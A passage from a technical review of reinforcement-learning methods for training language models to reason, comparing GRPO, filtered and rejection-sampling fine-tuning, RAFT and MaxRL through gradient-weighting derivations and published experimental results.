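If all eight responses have the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) At a pass rate of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards. The share rises to 43% at a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9, and to 92% at 0.01.

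Like GRPO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all wrong. When all eight answers are correct, it trains on all eight. If the model always solves the prompt, this can't raise its pass rate and may only make its solutions less varied.

### The common form

The two methods look very different at the level of single responses, but Davis and Recht show that their average updates are closely related. For one prompt with pass rate p, let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over the model's correct responses and g₋ the average over its wrong ones. Two identities hold:

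- ∇p = p · g₊. This is the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0.
- p · g₊ + (1−p) · g₋ = 0. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so raising some of them means lowering others, and the average over all responses is zero.

The second identity implies that g₋ points in the opposite direction to g₊, so making wrong responses less likely has the same average effect as making correct ones more likely, up to a scaling factor.

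Now take any method that gives correct responses a weight b and wrong ones a weight a. Its average update is

p · b · g₊ + (1−p) · a · g₋ = (b − a) · ∇p.

Only the difference between the two weights matters. If we write this difference as w(p), since it can depend on the pass rate, and average over prompts, the gradient becomes

∇J = E[ w(p) · ∇p ].

Three cases follow.

**Pooled filtering** puts all the correct responses into one training set and weights them equally. This gives b = 1 and a = 0, so w(p) = 1, and the method maximises the average pass rate, as the basic policy gradient does.

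Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can also average the loss over each prompt's correct responses, so that every solved prompt counts equally. Each correct response is then weighted by one divided by the fraction of the prompt's sampled responses that are correct. In large groups, this gives w(p) = 1/p, the derivative of log p, where p is the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly.

**GRPO.** Here b − a = √((1−p)/p) + √(p/(1−p)) = 1/√(p(1−p)). This is the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p.

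| Method | Maximises | w(p) | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled filtering | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, averaged per prompt | log p | 1/p | 1.11 | 10 |
| GRPO | 2 · arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Only the ratio of weights between prompts matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same number just changes the step size. Pooled filtering and GRPO both weight these two prompts equally, while averaging per prompt gives the harder one nine times as much weight. Unlike pooled filtering, GRPO gives prompts of medium difficulty less weight than easy or hard ones, with w = 2 at p = 0.5.

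These weights are limits for large groups. In a smaller group, b and a depend on how many of the other responses are correct, and Davis and Recht average over that number. At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, their formula gives a weight of 5.70 instead of 10 for per-prompt averaging, and 2.33 instead of 3.33 for GRPO. The weight for per-prompt averaging cannot exceed the group size, since a prompt with no correct response contributes nothing. Maximising log p exactly would require sampling until each prompt had a fixed number of correct responses. At a pass rate of 0.01, getting four correct responses would take about 400 samples.

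#### Two ways to measure the weight on a prompt

Pooled filtering gives both prompts a weight of 1 on ∇p. Since ∇p = p · g₊, the weight on g₊ is 0.9 for the easier prompt and 0.1 for the harder one, in line with the number of correct samples from each. This is consistent with the earlier point that pooled training sets contain far more solutions to easy problems.

The same difference explains why researchers describe GRPO in seemingly opposite ways. Tajwar and colleagues point out that w(p) rises for very easy prompts, while *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that GRPO gives less weight to both very easy and very hard ones. That paper compares the methods by the factor multiplying g₊ − g₋, the contrast between correct and wrong responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for MaxRL, a method from Tajwar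 and colleagues that approximates log p.

| Method | Factor in front of g₊ − g₋ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | p(1−p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| MaxRL | 1−p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both descriptions are correct, but this one better shows how large the updates are. Tajwar and colleagues measured gradients in an image-classification task. GRPO's gradients were largest at pass rates near 0.5 and very small for hard images, while MaxRL's were largest for the hardest images.

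#### Sampling rules as choices of objective

Rules about how many solutions to keep also change w(p). The Uniform version of DART collects 40 correct solutions per prompt, which is equivalent to averaging per prompt and so corresponds to log p. Its Prop2Diff version makes the number of correct solutions proportional to 1−p, which corresponds to w(p) = (1−p)/p. A prompt with p = 0.1 then gets a weight of 9, which is 81 times the weight of 0.11 at p = 0.9. The cap in ReST-EM lies between pooling and averaging, because it treats prompts equally only when they reach the cap. These correspondences are exact only if the solutions come from the model in training, whereas DART used another model's solutions.

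### Why the samples must be on-policy

Both identities in the derivation are averages over the current model's outputs, so they begin to fail after the first training step on a set of samples. For STaR, Yuan et al.'s RFT and ReST-EM, w(p) therefore describes at most the start of each round, after which the model is trained to imitate a fixed set of solutions.

When samples come from an older model, penalizing wrong responses is also no longer equivalent to rewarding correct ones. With samples from the current model, subtracting the same number from every weight does not change the average update, because the average of ∇ log π_θ over all responses is zero. With old samples that average is generally not zero, so subtracting a positive constant pushes the model away from everything the old model wrote, including its correct solutions. GRPO's ratio and clipping keep this mismatch small over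 a few steps, but they would not make GRPO suitable for a dataset collected long before.

### MaxRL

MaxRL (Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning) starts from the observation that log p gives more weight to hard prompts than the average pass rate does. Tajwar and colleagues relate the two objectives through a series:

log p = − Σ (1−p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1−p)^k is 1 − pass@k, taking the gradient of both sides gives

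∇ log p = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k.

Maximising log p means maximising a weighted sum of pass@k over every k, with less weight on larger k. The basic policy gradient keeps only the first term, pass@1.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1−p)^(k−1) · ∇p, so each term contributes (1−p)^(k−1) to the weight w(p). At p = 0.9, the contributions are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the first one makes up most of the total of 1.11. At p = 0.1, they are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with a total of 10. The first term is then a poor approximation, and the first eight together give 5.70. If the series stops after T terms, the weight is

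w_T(p) = (1 − (1−p)^T) / p.

#### Dividing by the number of successes

The whole truncated sum can be estimated by sampling N responses to a prompt and averaging ∇ log π_θ over the K correct ones, skipping the prompt if K is zero. This avoids the cumbersome work of estimating each pass@k term separately. The basic policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 also sums ∇ log π_θ over the correct responses, but divides by N instead of K.

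If at least one response is correct, the average over the correct responses is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. This happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, and otherwise the estimate is zero. Its expected value is therefore (1 − (1−p)^N) · ∇p/p, which is the gradient of the series with T = N terms. Extra samples only reduce noise in the basic policy gradient, but here they also bring the objective closer to log p. The family of methods in *RL2ML* (2026) preserves this exact match between group size and objective.

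Davis and Recht also analyse this estimator, which they call rejection sampling. Up to this point, MaxRL is therefore on-policy rejection-sampling fine-tuning with an average per prompt.

#### Bringing the wrong samples back

When few responses are correct, an average over them is noisy. Tajwar and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average of ∇ log π_θ over all N responses, including the wrong ones. This is a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that one subtracts to cancel some of the noise. The resulting advantage is

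A_i = (r_i − mean) / mean,

which differs from GRPO's only in dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. In the group of eight with two correct responses, the methods assign these weights. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the group.

| Method | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
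|---|---|---|
| Pooled filtering | 1 | 0 |
| Filtering, averaged per prompt | 4 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| MaxRL | +3 | −1 |

The control variate subtracts 1 from both weights in the second row, which turns 4 and 0 into 3 and −1. In RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL, a correct response counts three times as much as a wrong one, so their updates for this group point in the same direction and differ only in size. The choice between them matters only because training combines updates from many prompts.

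Subtracting the average preserves MaxRL's objective only if it is done for every group, including groups with no correct response, where every response would get a weight of −1. Tajwar and colleagues skip those groups because this is simpler and worked better in their tests. Skipping them removes one term of the series, so N responses correspond to N−1 terms. Subtracting the average, which acts as a control variate, is not proven to reduce noise, but it generally did in their measurements, especially with small groups.

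### What the experiments found

Tajwar and colleagues first tested the theory on image classification, where ordinary supervised training can maximise log p exactly. They trained a network from scratch to classify ImageNet images, starting from a pass rate of about 0.1%. The basic policy gradient made almost no progress. GRPO improved with more samples per image but remained behind MaxRL. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to supervised training.

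Another experiment trained a language model of about three million parameters to find paths through mazes, after a short supervised phase that taught it the output format. The training set had a million different mazes, so the model had little chance to memorise them. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

The GSM8K experiment tests the opposite case, in which the model sees a small dataset many times. SmolLM2-360M-Instruct makes 50 passes over the training set. The table gives final results from this experiment and from a longer maze run, both with 128 samples per prompt. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the output varied, and PKPO directly maximises pass@k for one chosen k, here 16.

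| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, the methods differed by less than six points at pass@1 but by 35 at pass@1024. RLOO and GRPO learned faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. RLOO and GRPO moved most problems to a pass rate of either 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept many in between. Their pass@k also fell far below the starting model's, while MaxRL's stayed above it for much of the run.

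MaxRL beat PKPO on pass@16 on GSM8K, by 60.3% to 53.6%, although this version of PKPO directly maximises pass@16. Optimising a metric directly is therefore not always the best way to improve it. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining signals from every k makes better use of the samples, but they leave this for later work.

Two further comparisons varied the weight function. The first used 1/(2√p), which favours hard prompts less strongly than MaxRL's weight does and, unlike GRPO's, does not rise again for easy ones. It scored about 20 points below MaxRL at pass@2048 on GSM8K. The second used p(1−p), which gives the most weight to prompts of medium difficulty, and scored about 30 points below MaxRL. GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts therefore can't fully explain its weaker results, since a method without it also trailed MaxRL.

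#### Larger models

The most realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO at pass@1. At large k, GRPO did worse relative to the base model, while MaxRL exceeded both in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

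MaxRL also helped when there was no verifier and the model's most common answer was used as its final answer. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the 4B model scored 14.0% with MaxRL and 7.0% with GRPO, the same as the base model. On MATH-500, the scores were 74.0% for MaxRL, 72.4% for GRPO and 69.8% for the base model.

Tajwar and colleagues also gave three versions of the 4B model 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. The base model and the GRPO version each solved 23 problems at least once, while the MaxRL version solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. They take this as a sign that MaxRL can add abilities the base model lacks. The evidence is thin, because the MaxRL version found only 15 correct solutions to those three problems, an average of five per problem. Uniform guessing would produce about four per problem in 4,096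 attempts, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

As further evidence, they report that the base model assigned these 15 solutions a lower probability per token than its own wrong solutions. But a model normally assigns its own text a high probability, whether or not it can solve the problem. A better comparison would have been with MaxRL's solutions to problems that both models can solve.

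The results for pass@k are more convincing, because they agree across mazes, school problems and competition mathematics. But the maze and GSM8K models were tiny, and all methods used the same learning rate within each of these settings, so separate tuning might have helped some of the baselines. The comparisons show that the weight on each prompt can matter a great deal, but they did not include plain filtered fine-tuning, so they don't show whether MaxRL needs the incorrect samples.

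#### Evidence from other work

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs along with proofs that a checker called Verus could verify, using MaxRL's division by the mean. Early exploratory runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between this and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Yang chose MaxRL's version for its mathematical properties and stresses that the runs were not a controlled comparison. The runs suggest that the large gains Tajwar and colleagues found may depend on the task, but they neither confirm nor refute those gains.

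*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. The method treats every reward threshold as a separate test that a response can pass or fail, and maximises the average log-probability of passing. On a task of making code run faster, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program, while the best of 1,024 programs sampled with the new method ran 7.7 times faster. This extends the idea to new tasks, but it isn't an independent replication, because Tajwar is a co-author.

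### Is any weighting best?

Davis and Recht doubt that any of these objectives is better in general, and see no reason to prefer another function to the plain pass rate. For a single prompt, log p and 2 · arcsin √p both increase with p, so whatever maximises one of the three maximises the others. With many prompts, the objectives still share an optimum if the model is expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly every time. They compare the choice to the one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better option varies by task.

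They also question calling log p "maximum likelihood". In ordinary supervised learning, the likelihood is the probability of a particular correct output in the data. A reasoning problem has many correct responses, and p is the probability of producing any of them. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the correct final answer as the observed data and the chain of thought as a hidden variable.

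The objectives rank models differently when a model can't solve every prompt. Suppose training can lead to one of two models. Model A solves each of two prompts half the time, while Model B always solves one and solves the other 1% of the time.

| Average over the two prompts | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (pooled filtering) | 0.500 | 0.505 | B |
| log p (averaged per prompt, MaxRL) | −0.69 | −2.30 | A |
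| 2 · arcsin √p (GRPO) | 1.57 | 1.67 | B |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.548 | A |

Someone who can try only once should slightly prefer model B, while someone with ten attempts and a verifier should strongly prefer model A. The best objective can therefore depend on how people will use the model. Model A also provides more training signal for the next update, because it regularly produces correct samples for both prompts. Model B has almost stopped producing them for one prompt, which may explain how MaxRL can eventually overtake GRPO even at pass@1.

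Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice of function may affect how training proceeds even when the optimum is the same, but their paper contains no experiments. The maze results suggest that this effect can be large enough to leave training far short of the optimum. GRPO stalled at 39.6% on a task where the same small model reached 84.4% with MaxRL.

The weights may matter mainly because they influence which samples the model generates later. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by maximum likelihood on samples saved from GRPO, RLOO and MaxRL runs, in their original order. This recovered the performance of all three online runs and exceeded their pass@k at large k on AIME and MATH500. But the samples came from models that the policy-gradient methods had already improved, so the experiment does not show that maximum likelihood alone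 would have produced equally good ones.

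## Does GRPO do better when both methods get the same prompts and verifier?

GRPO has outperformed filtered fine-tuning in most experiments, by margins ranging from almost nothing to more than ten points. The gap is usually small when both methods keep sampling from the current model. Chaudhry found a large gap when filtered fine-tuning drew all its samples from the base model. All these comparisons used models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

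### Expert iteration against PPO

The first careful comparison came before GRPO was widely used. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with expert iteration and with PPO. Their expert iteration is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in several rounds. In each round, they drew 96 solutions per training question at temperature 1.0, removed wrong and duplicate ones, added the rest to the solutions from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model again on the combined set. PPO started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, drew four samples per question, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model.

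| Method | 7B, greedy | 13B, greedy | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

Expert iteration did best on every measure and stopped improving after two rounds. PPO using a reward from a neural network trained to predict correctness reached 46% and 51% with greedy decoding, still below expert iteration.

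Havrilla and colleagues expected PPO to need far fewer samples than expert iteration, but they report that both needed at most about a million. The two totals are only roughly similar, since the paper's settings imply about 720,000 samples per round of expert iteration and about 256,000 for a whole PPO run.

Havrilla and colleagues give two reasons why expert iteration kept up with PPO. First, PPO often does well in environments that respond unpredictably, whereas adding a token to a text always has the same result. Second, PPO explored little, since the model rarely moved far beyond solutions the fine-tuned model already produced, and pass@96 levelled off early in training. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because PPO used LoRA and continued from the fine-tuned model, while expert iteration did neither. They found that expert iteration needed to restart from the pre-trained model to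 get its best results.

### New samples in every iteration

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT, a form of filtered fine-tuning, with GRPO on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, both methods took 1,024 problems, drew four responses to each from the current model, and updated the model before sampling again, so RAFT never trained on samples more than one iteration old. The researchers say they tuned every method to its best performance, but they also describe RAFT's settings as the same as GRPO's.

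The next table gives the average accuracy of 16 responses per problem, sampled at temperature 1.0, on MATH500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. REINFORCE here uses a reward of 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
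| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 2.5 on the LLaMA model. RAFT++ reduced the gaps to 0.2 and 0.8 points. With the Qwen model, RAFT++ did better than GRPO on Olympiad Bench and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. The table does not include the variation across repeated runs, so differences this small do not establish which method is better.

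#### RAFT++

RAFT makes several updates on each batch of samples, so by the last update the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. RAFT++ corrects for this by applying GRPO's importance ratio and clipping to each token of the correct responses. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token that had probability 0.5 at sampling stops contributing once its probability passes 0.6, whereas plain RAFT would keep raising it until the next batch. RAFT++ is equivalent to GRPO with a weight of 1 on every correct response and 0 on every wrong one.

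Clipping was essential, since RAFT with the importance ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. The ratio gives more weight to tokens that have already become more likely, so a few of them can dominate an update. Xiong and colleagues suspect that clipping is rarely needed but matters a lot when the ratio is far from 1.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO later overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time. Xiong and colleagues conclude that RAFT++ gains quickly by concentrating on solutions that already work, then runs out of new solutions to learn from.

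A test of this explanation on the LLaMA model raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The change mostly affects unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before clipping instead of 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can't reach either upper limit. Entropy stayed higher, and the model earned more reward late in training than with ordinary RAFT++. This supports the idea that falling entropy causes the slowdown, although the evidence is limited to one model's reward on its training problems.

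#### What GRPO adds to REINFORCE

Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO does better than REINFORCE. They trained the LLaMA model with several versions of REINFORCE, each with one change:

- Removing problems with four wrong responses gave the largest gain in reward.
- Removing problems with four correct responses helped little.
- Removing both kinds gave slightly more reward than removing only the all-wrong ones, and kept entropy steadier. This version is Reinforce-Rej.
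- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.
- Subtracting the mean reward within each problem, without removing anything, did not raise the reward and made the model drift further from its starting point.

When all four responses to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE with these rewards gives each a weight of −1, so the update pushes the model away from all four without pushing it towards any particular alternative. GRPO gives them all a weight of zero, which drops the problem from the update. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to dropping these problems, and very little to its standardised rewards.

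The last result in the list doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the mean also gives four wrong responses a weight of zero, so that version should have gained much of the same benefit. Removing a problem may have an effect that setting its weights to zero doesn't. For example, if the code then averages the loss over fewer responses, each remaining response counts for more.

The finding also doesn't explain why GRPO beats RAFT, because both methods ignore problems with no correct response, as filtered fine-tuning does in general.

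### Is GRPO itself a kind of filtered fine-tuning?

If the two methods perform alike when both use new samples, they may be nearly the same method. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that they are, given two common assumptions about text generation. The first is that the state is the text so far, so each choice of token leads to exactly one next state. The second is that the reward depends only on the finished response and every token shares the credit equally. Under these assumptions, writing a response amounts to a single choice among all possible texts, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a contextual bandit problem, so there is no need for methods that assign credit to individual steps.

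They then simplify GRPO's objective in four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which other researchers had found to have little effect.
2. Assume that every importance ratio stays within the clipping limits, so that clipping can be left out.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since all tokens in a response have the same one.
4. Separate the correct responses from the wrong ones.

This leaves a weighted sum that raises the likelihood of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

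Samineni and colleagues' algebra is correct, but the method they treat as equivalent to GRPO does more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It also trains on wrong responses, giving correct ones a constant weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. In practice, it keeps importance ratios and clipping, and it skips groups that are all right or all wrong. This makes it nearly identical to Reinforce-Rej, although they describe Reinforce-Rej as leaving out wrong samples. Their result is good evidence that the changing weights GRPO gives responses matter little, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn as much from correct responses alone.

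The experiments also included a correct-only version. Every method sampled five responses per problem from the current model at temperature 0.6 and used the same learning rate. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong responses | Correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
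| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | 56.0% | 54.9% | 56.9% |

On GSM8K, the correct-only version trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points, much as plain RAFT did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. On Countdown, it ranged from 6.3 points ahead of GRPO to 17.9 points behind. The KL penalty explains part of the lead, since GRPO without it reached 42.4% on the same model. The large deficit on the 1.5B model has no similarly simple explanation.

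Samineni and colleagues also tested two larger models, but only with the version that includes wrong responses. On GSM8K, it scored 83.7% with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, against 82.4% for GRPO, and 91.5% with Qwen3-8B, against 92.1% for GRPO. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct had scored 0.07% before training. A model built for mathematics should do much better than that on school problems, so it was probably giving answers in a format the verifier could not read. When much of the gain comes from learning an answer format, any method that teaches the format will look about as good as GRPO.

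Their version of GRPO divides a response's advantage equally among its tokens. A long wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training favors longer wrong responses. On Countdown, wrong responses grew much longer during training with GRPO and with the version that used wrong responses, but not with the correct-only version.

### Simplified losses on small models

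Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) took a less favourable view of filtered fine-tuning in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*. They tested GRPO's components on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using LoRA, 1,800 GSM8K problems and eight responses per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Their proposed method, RGRA, keeps GRPO's advantage and KL penalty but removes the importance ratio and clipping. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

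| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| RAFT | 14.1% | 67.0% | 41.8% |
| REINFORCE with raw rewards | 44.7% | 63.6% | 41.1% |
| GRPO | 50.9% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| RGRA | 53.1% | 72.7% | 43.3% |

With RAFT, the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps and wrote only minimal answers. GRPO without negative advantages also collapsed on that model. RAFT improved the two larger models by 5.9 and 3.9 points, compared with 9.9 and 5.1 for GRPO. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, which is too strong given RAFT's gains on the larger models.

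The format reward may have contributed to the collapse. In this experiment, RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of eight responses to each problem, even if all eight are wrong. A bare wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, so it can enter the training set, and on many problems the smallest model produced nothing better. A filter that accepted only correct answers would have discarded these answers, but Carrino and colleagues did not test one.

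The REINFORCE in this table also differs from the one Xiong and colleagues used. Its rewards are never negative, so training never pushes the model away from a response. This makes it close to filtered fine-tuning with a small extra weight on well-formatted wrong answers. It became unstable even on the 1.5B model.

RGRA matched or beat GRPO on GSM8K and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons across nine benchmarks. Carrino and colleagues infer that clipping is unnecessary, while Xiong and colleagues found that it helped RAFT considerably. These findings are compatible because RGRA's formula assumes that each update uses samples from the current model, so the importance ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. RAFT made several updates on each batch, so clipping can help.

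### Samples drawn once from the base model

In all the comparisons with GRPO so far, filtered fine-tuning sampled from the model as it trained. STaR, Yuan et al.'s RFT and ReST-EM instead collect a whole dataset before training on it, and Chaudhry compared GRPO with that kind of procedure. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on puzzles about sets of integers. One puzzle takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones and then those divisible by 8, squares each, reverses the digits of each square and asks for the median, which is 652. A program generates the puzzles and computes their answers, so the grading has no labelling errors.

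The training puzzles came in three sets. The "easy" set had 100 puzzles that the base model got right at least six times in eight. The "mixed" set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard puzzles. The "curated" set had the 73 puzzles from the mixed set that the base model got right between one and seven times in eight. GRPO can learn only from groups with both correct and wrong responses, so the curated set gave filtered fine-tuning the puzzles that GRPO would effectively have learned from in the mixed set.

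Each method was used to train three models on each set, with different random seeds. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods had 19,200 samples. Filtered fine-tuning drew 192 per puzzle at the start, and GRPO drew eight for each of eight puzzles at every one of its 300 steps. On the curated set, filtered fine-tuning had only the 14,016 samples for its 73 puzzles, while GRPO still had 19,200.

The tuning favoured filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry tried three learning rates and three numbers of passes over the data on each puzzle set, 27 runs in all, and kept the best on validation puzzles. GRPO had no tuning runs, but its settings came almost unchanged from a recipe that Bauer and colleagues had published for the same kind of puzzle, so they were unlikely to be a poor fit.

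Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the predictions and a criterion for success before any training. To meet the criterion, a difference had to exceed twice the standard deviation across seeds and have the same sign on a separate set of harder puzzles. Chaudhry registered only one comparison between the methods, on curated puzzles, and added the other two after seeing the test results.

| Training puzzles | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Gap |
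|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

These are accuracies with greedy decoding on 300 test puzzles. The base model scored 67.3%. All three gaps met the criterion. GRPO's extra samples cannot explain its lead on the curated puzzles, because the lead was nearly as large when the sample budgets were equal.

Two control runs tested whether GRPO's gain depended on the verifier. With the same puzzles and settings but random rewards, accuracy fell to 47.7%. With a format reward, given for stating an answer clearly whether or not it was correct, accuracy was 63.7%. But the format reward raised the accuracy of sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%, while filtered fine-tuning raised it only to between 51.2% and 54.4%. Better formatting could therefore explain all of filtered fine-tuning's gain in sampled accuracy.

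#### Where GRPO gained

Hard test puzzles accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain with the mixed training set and 76% with the curated set. Filtered fine-tuning did not clearly raise the base model's score of 29.0% on these puzzles, but GRPO reached 58.0% after training on the mixed set and 52.7% after the curated set. Training with GRPO on easy puzzles alone still raised the score to 40.7%. All the trained models scored between 92% and 97% on easy test puzzles.

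Neither method raised pass@64, but GRPO still did better when models had fewer attempts. GRPO models solved 87.4% to 92.7% of 100 test puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 80.3% for the base model and 83.0% to 84.9% for filtered fine-tuning.

#### Choosing the puzzles and refreshing the samples

Chaudhry predicted that curated puzzles would let filtered fine-tuning close most of its gap with GRPO. If GRPO's strength came mainly from automatically selecting useful problems, selecting them for filtered fine-tuning should have helped it too. Instead, filtered fine-tuning did 2.7 points worse with the curated set than with the mixed one. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so Chaudhry concludes only that curation did not help.

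The result is less surprising given which puzzles curation removed. Of the 27 excluded puzzles, 20 were hard ones that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With 192 samples, the model solved most of these 20 at least once, so curation removed some of the few correct solutions to hard puzzles available for filtered fine-tuning.

A further experiment ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated puzzles, with 64 samples per puzzle in each round. The later rounds sampled from the newly trained model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO. Sampled accuracy rose from 51.2% to 58.5%, a similar share of the gap to GRPO's 76.3%. The three-round version also took more training steps and had more correct solutions to learn from, so newer samples may not account for the whole gain. But it reused settings chosen for single-round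 training, and tuning them for three rounds might have improved its results.

#### Cut-off answers and other limits

GRPO made the model write longer solutions, and more of them hit the token limit and scored zero. On the test puzzles, about 8% of responses hit the limit after GRPO training on the mixed or curated set, compared with 2% to 3% after filtered fine-tuning. The puzzle runs did not divide each response's advantage by its length, so the length effect that Samineni and colleagues describe cannot fully explain the longer solutions. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points when Chaudhry counted every cut-off response from filtered fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong.

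On the harder puzzles, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points, but the token limit cut off between 20% and 55% of its responses, depending on the run, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. When the limit was doubled for evaluation, GRPO's lead with curated training puzzles grew to 15.0 points on the ordinary test and 11.5 on the harder one. The token limit therefore seems to have hidden part of GRPO's advantage.

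The experiment covers one synthetic task, one base model and LoRA training only. All three seeds of filtered fine-tuning used the same set of base-model samples, so their spread understates the uncertainty. Filtered fine-tuning also had no cap on solutions per puzzle. GRPO gained mainly on hard puzzles, so a cap might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry concludes only that this filtered fine-tuning recipe lost to GRPO at this budget.

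### Why the gaps differ

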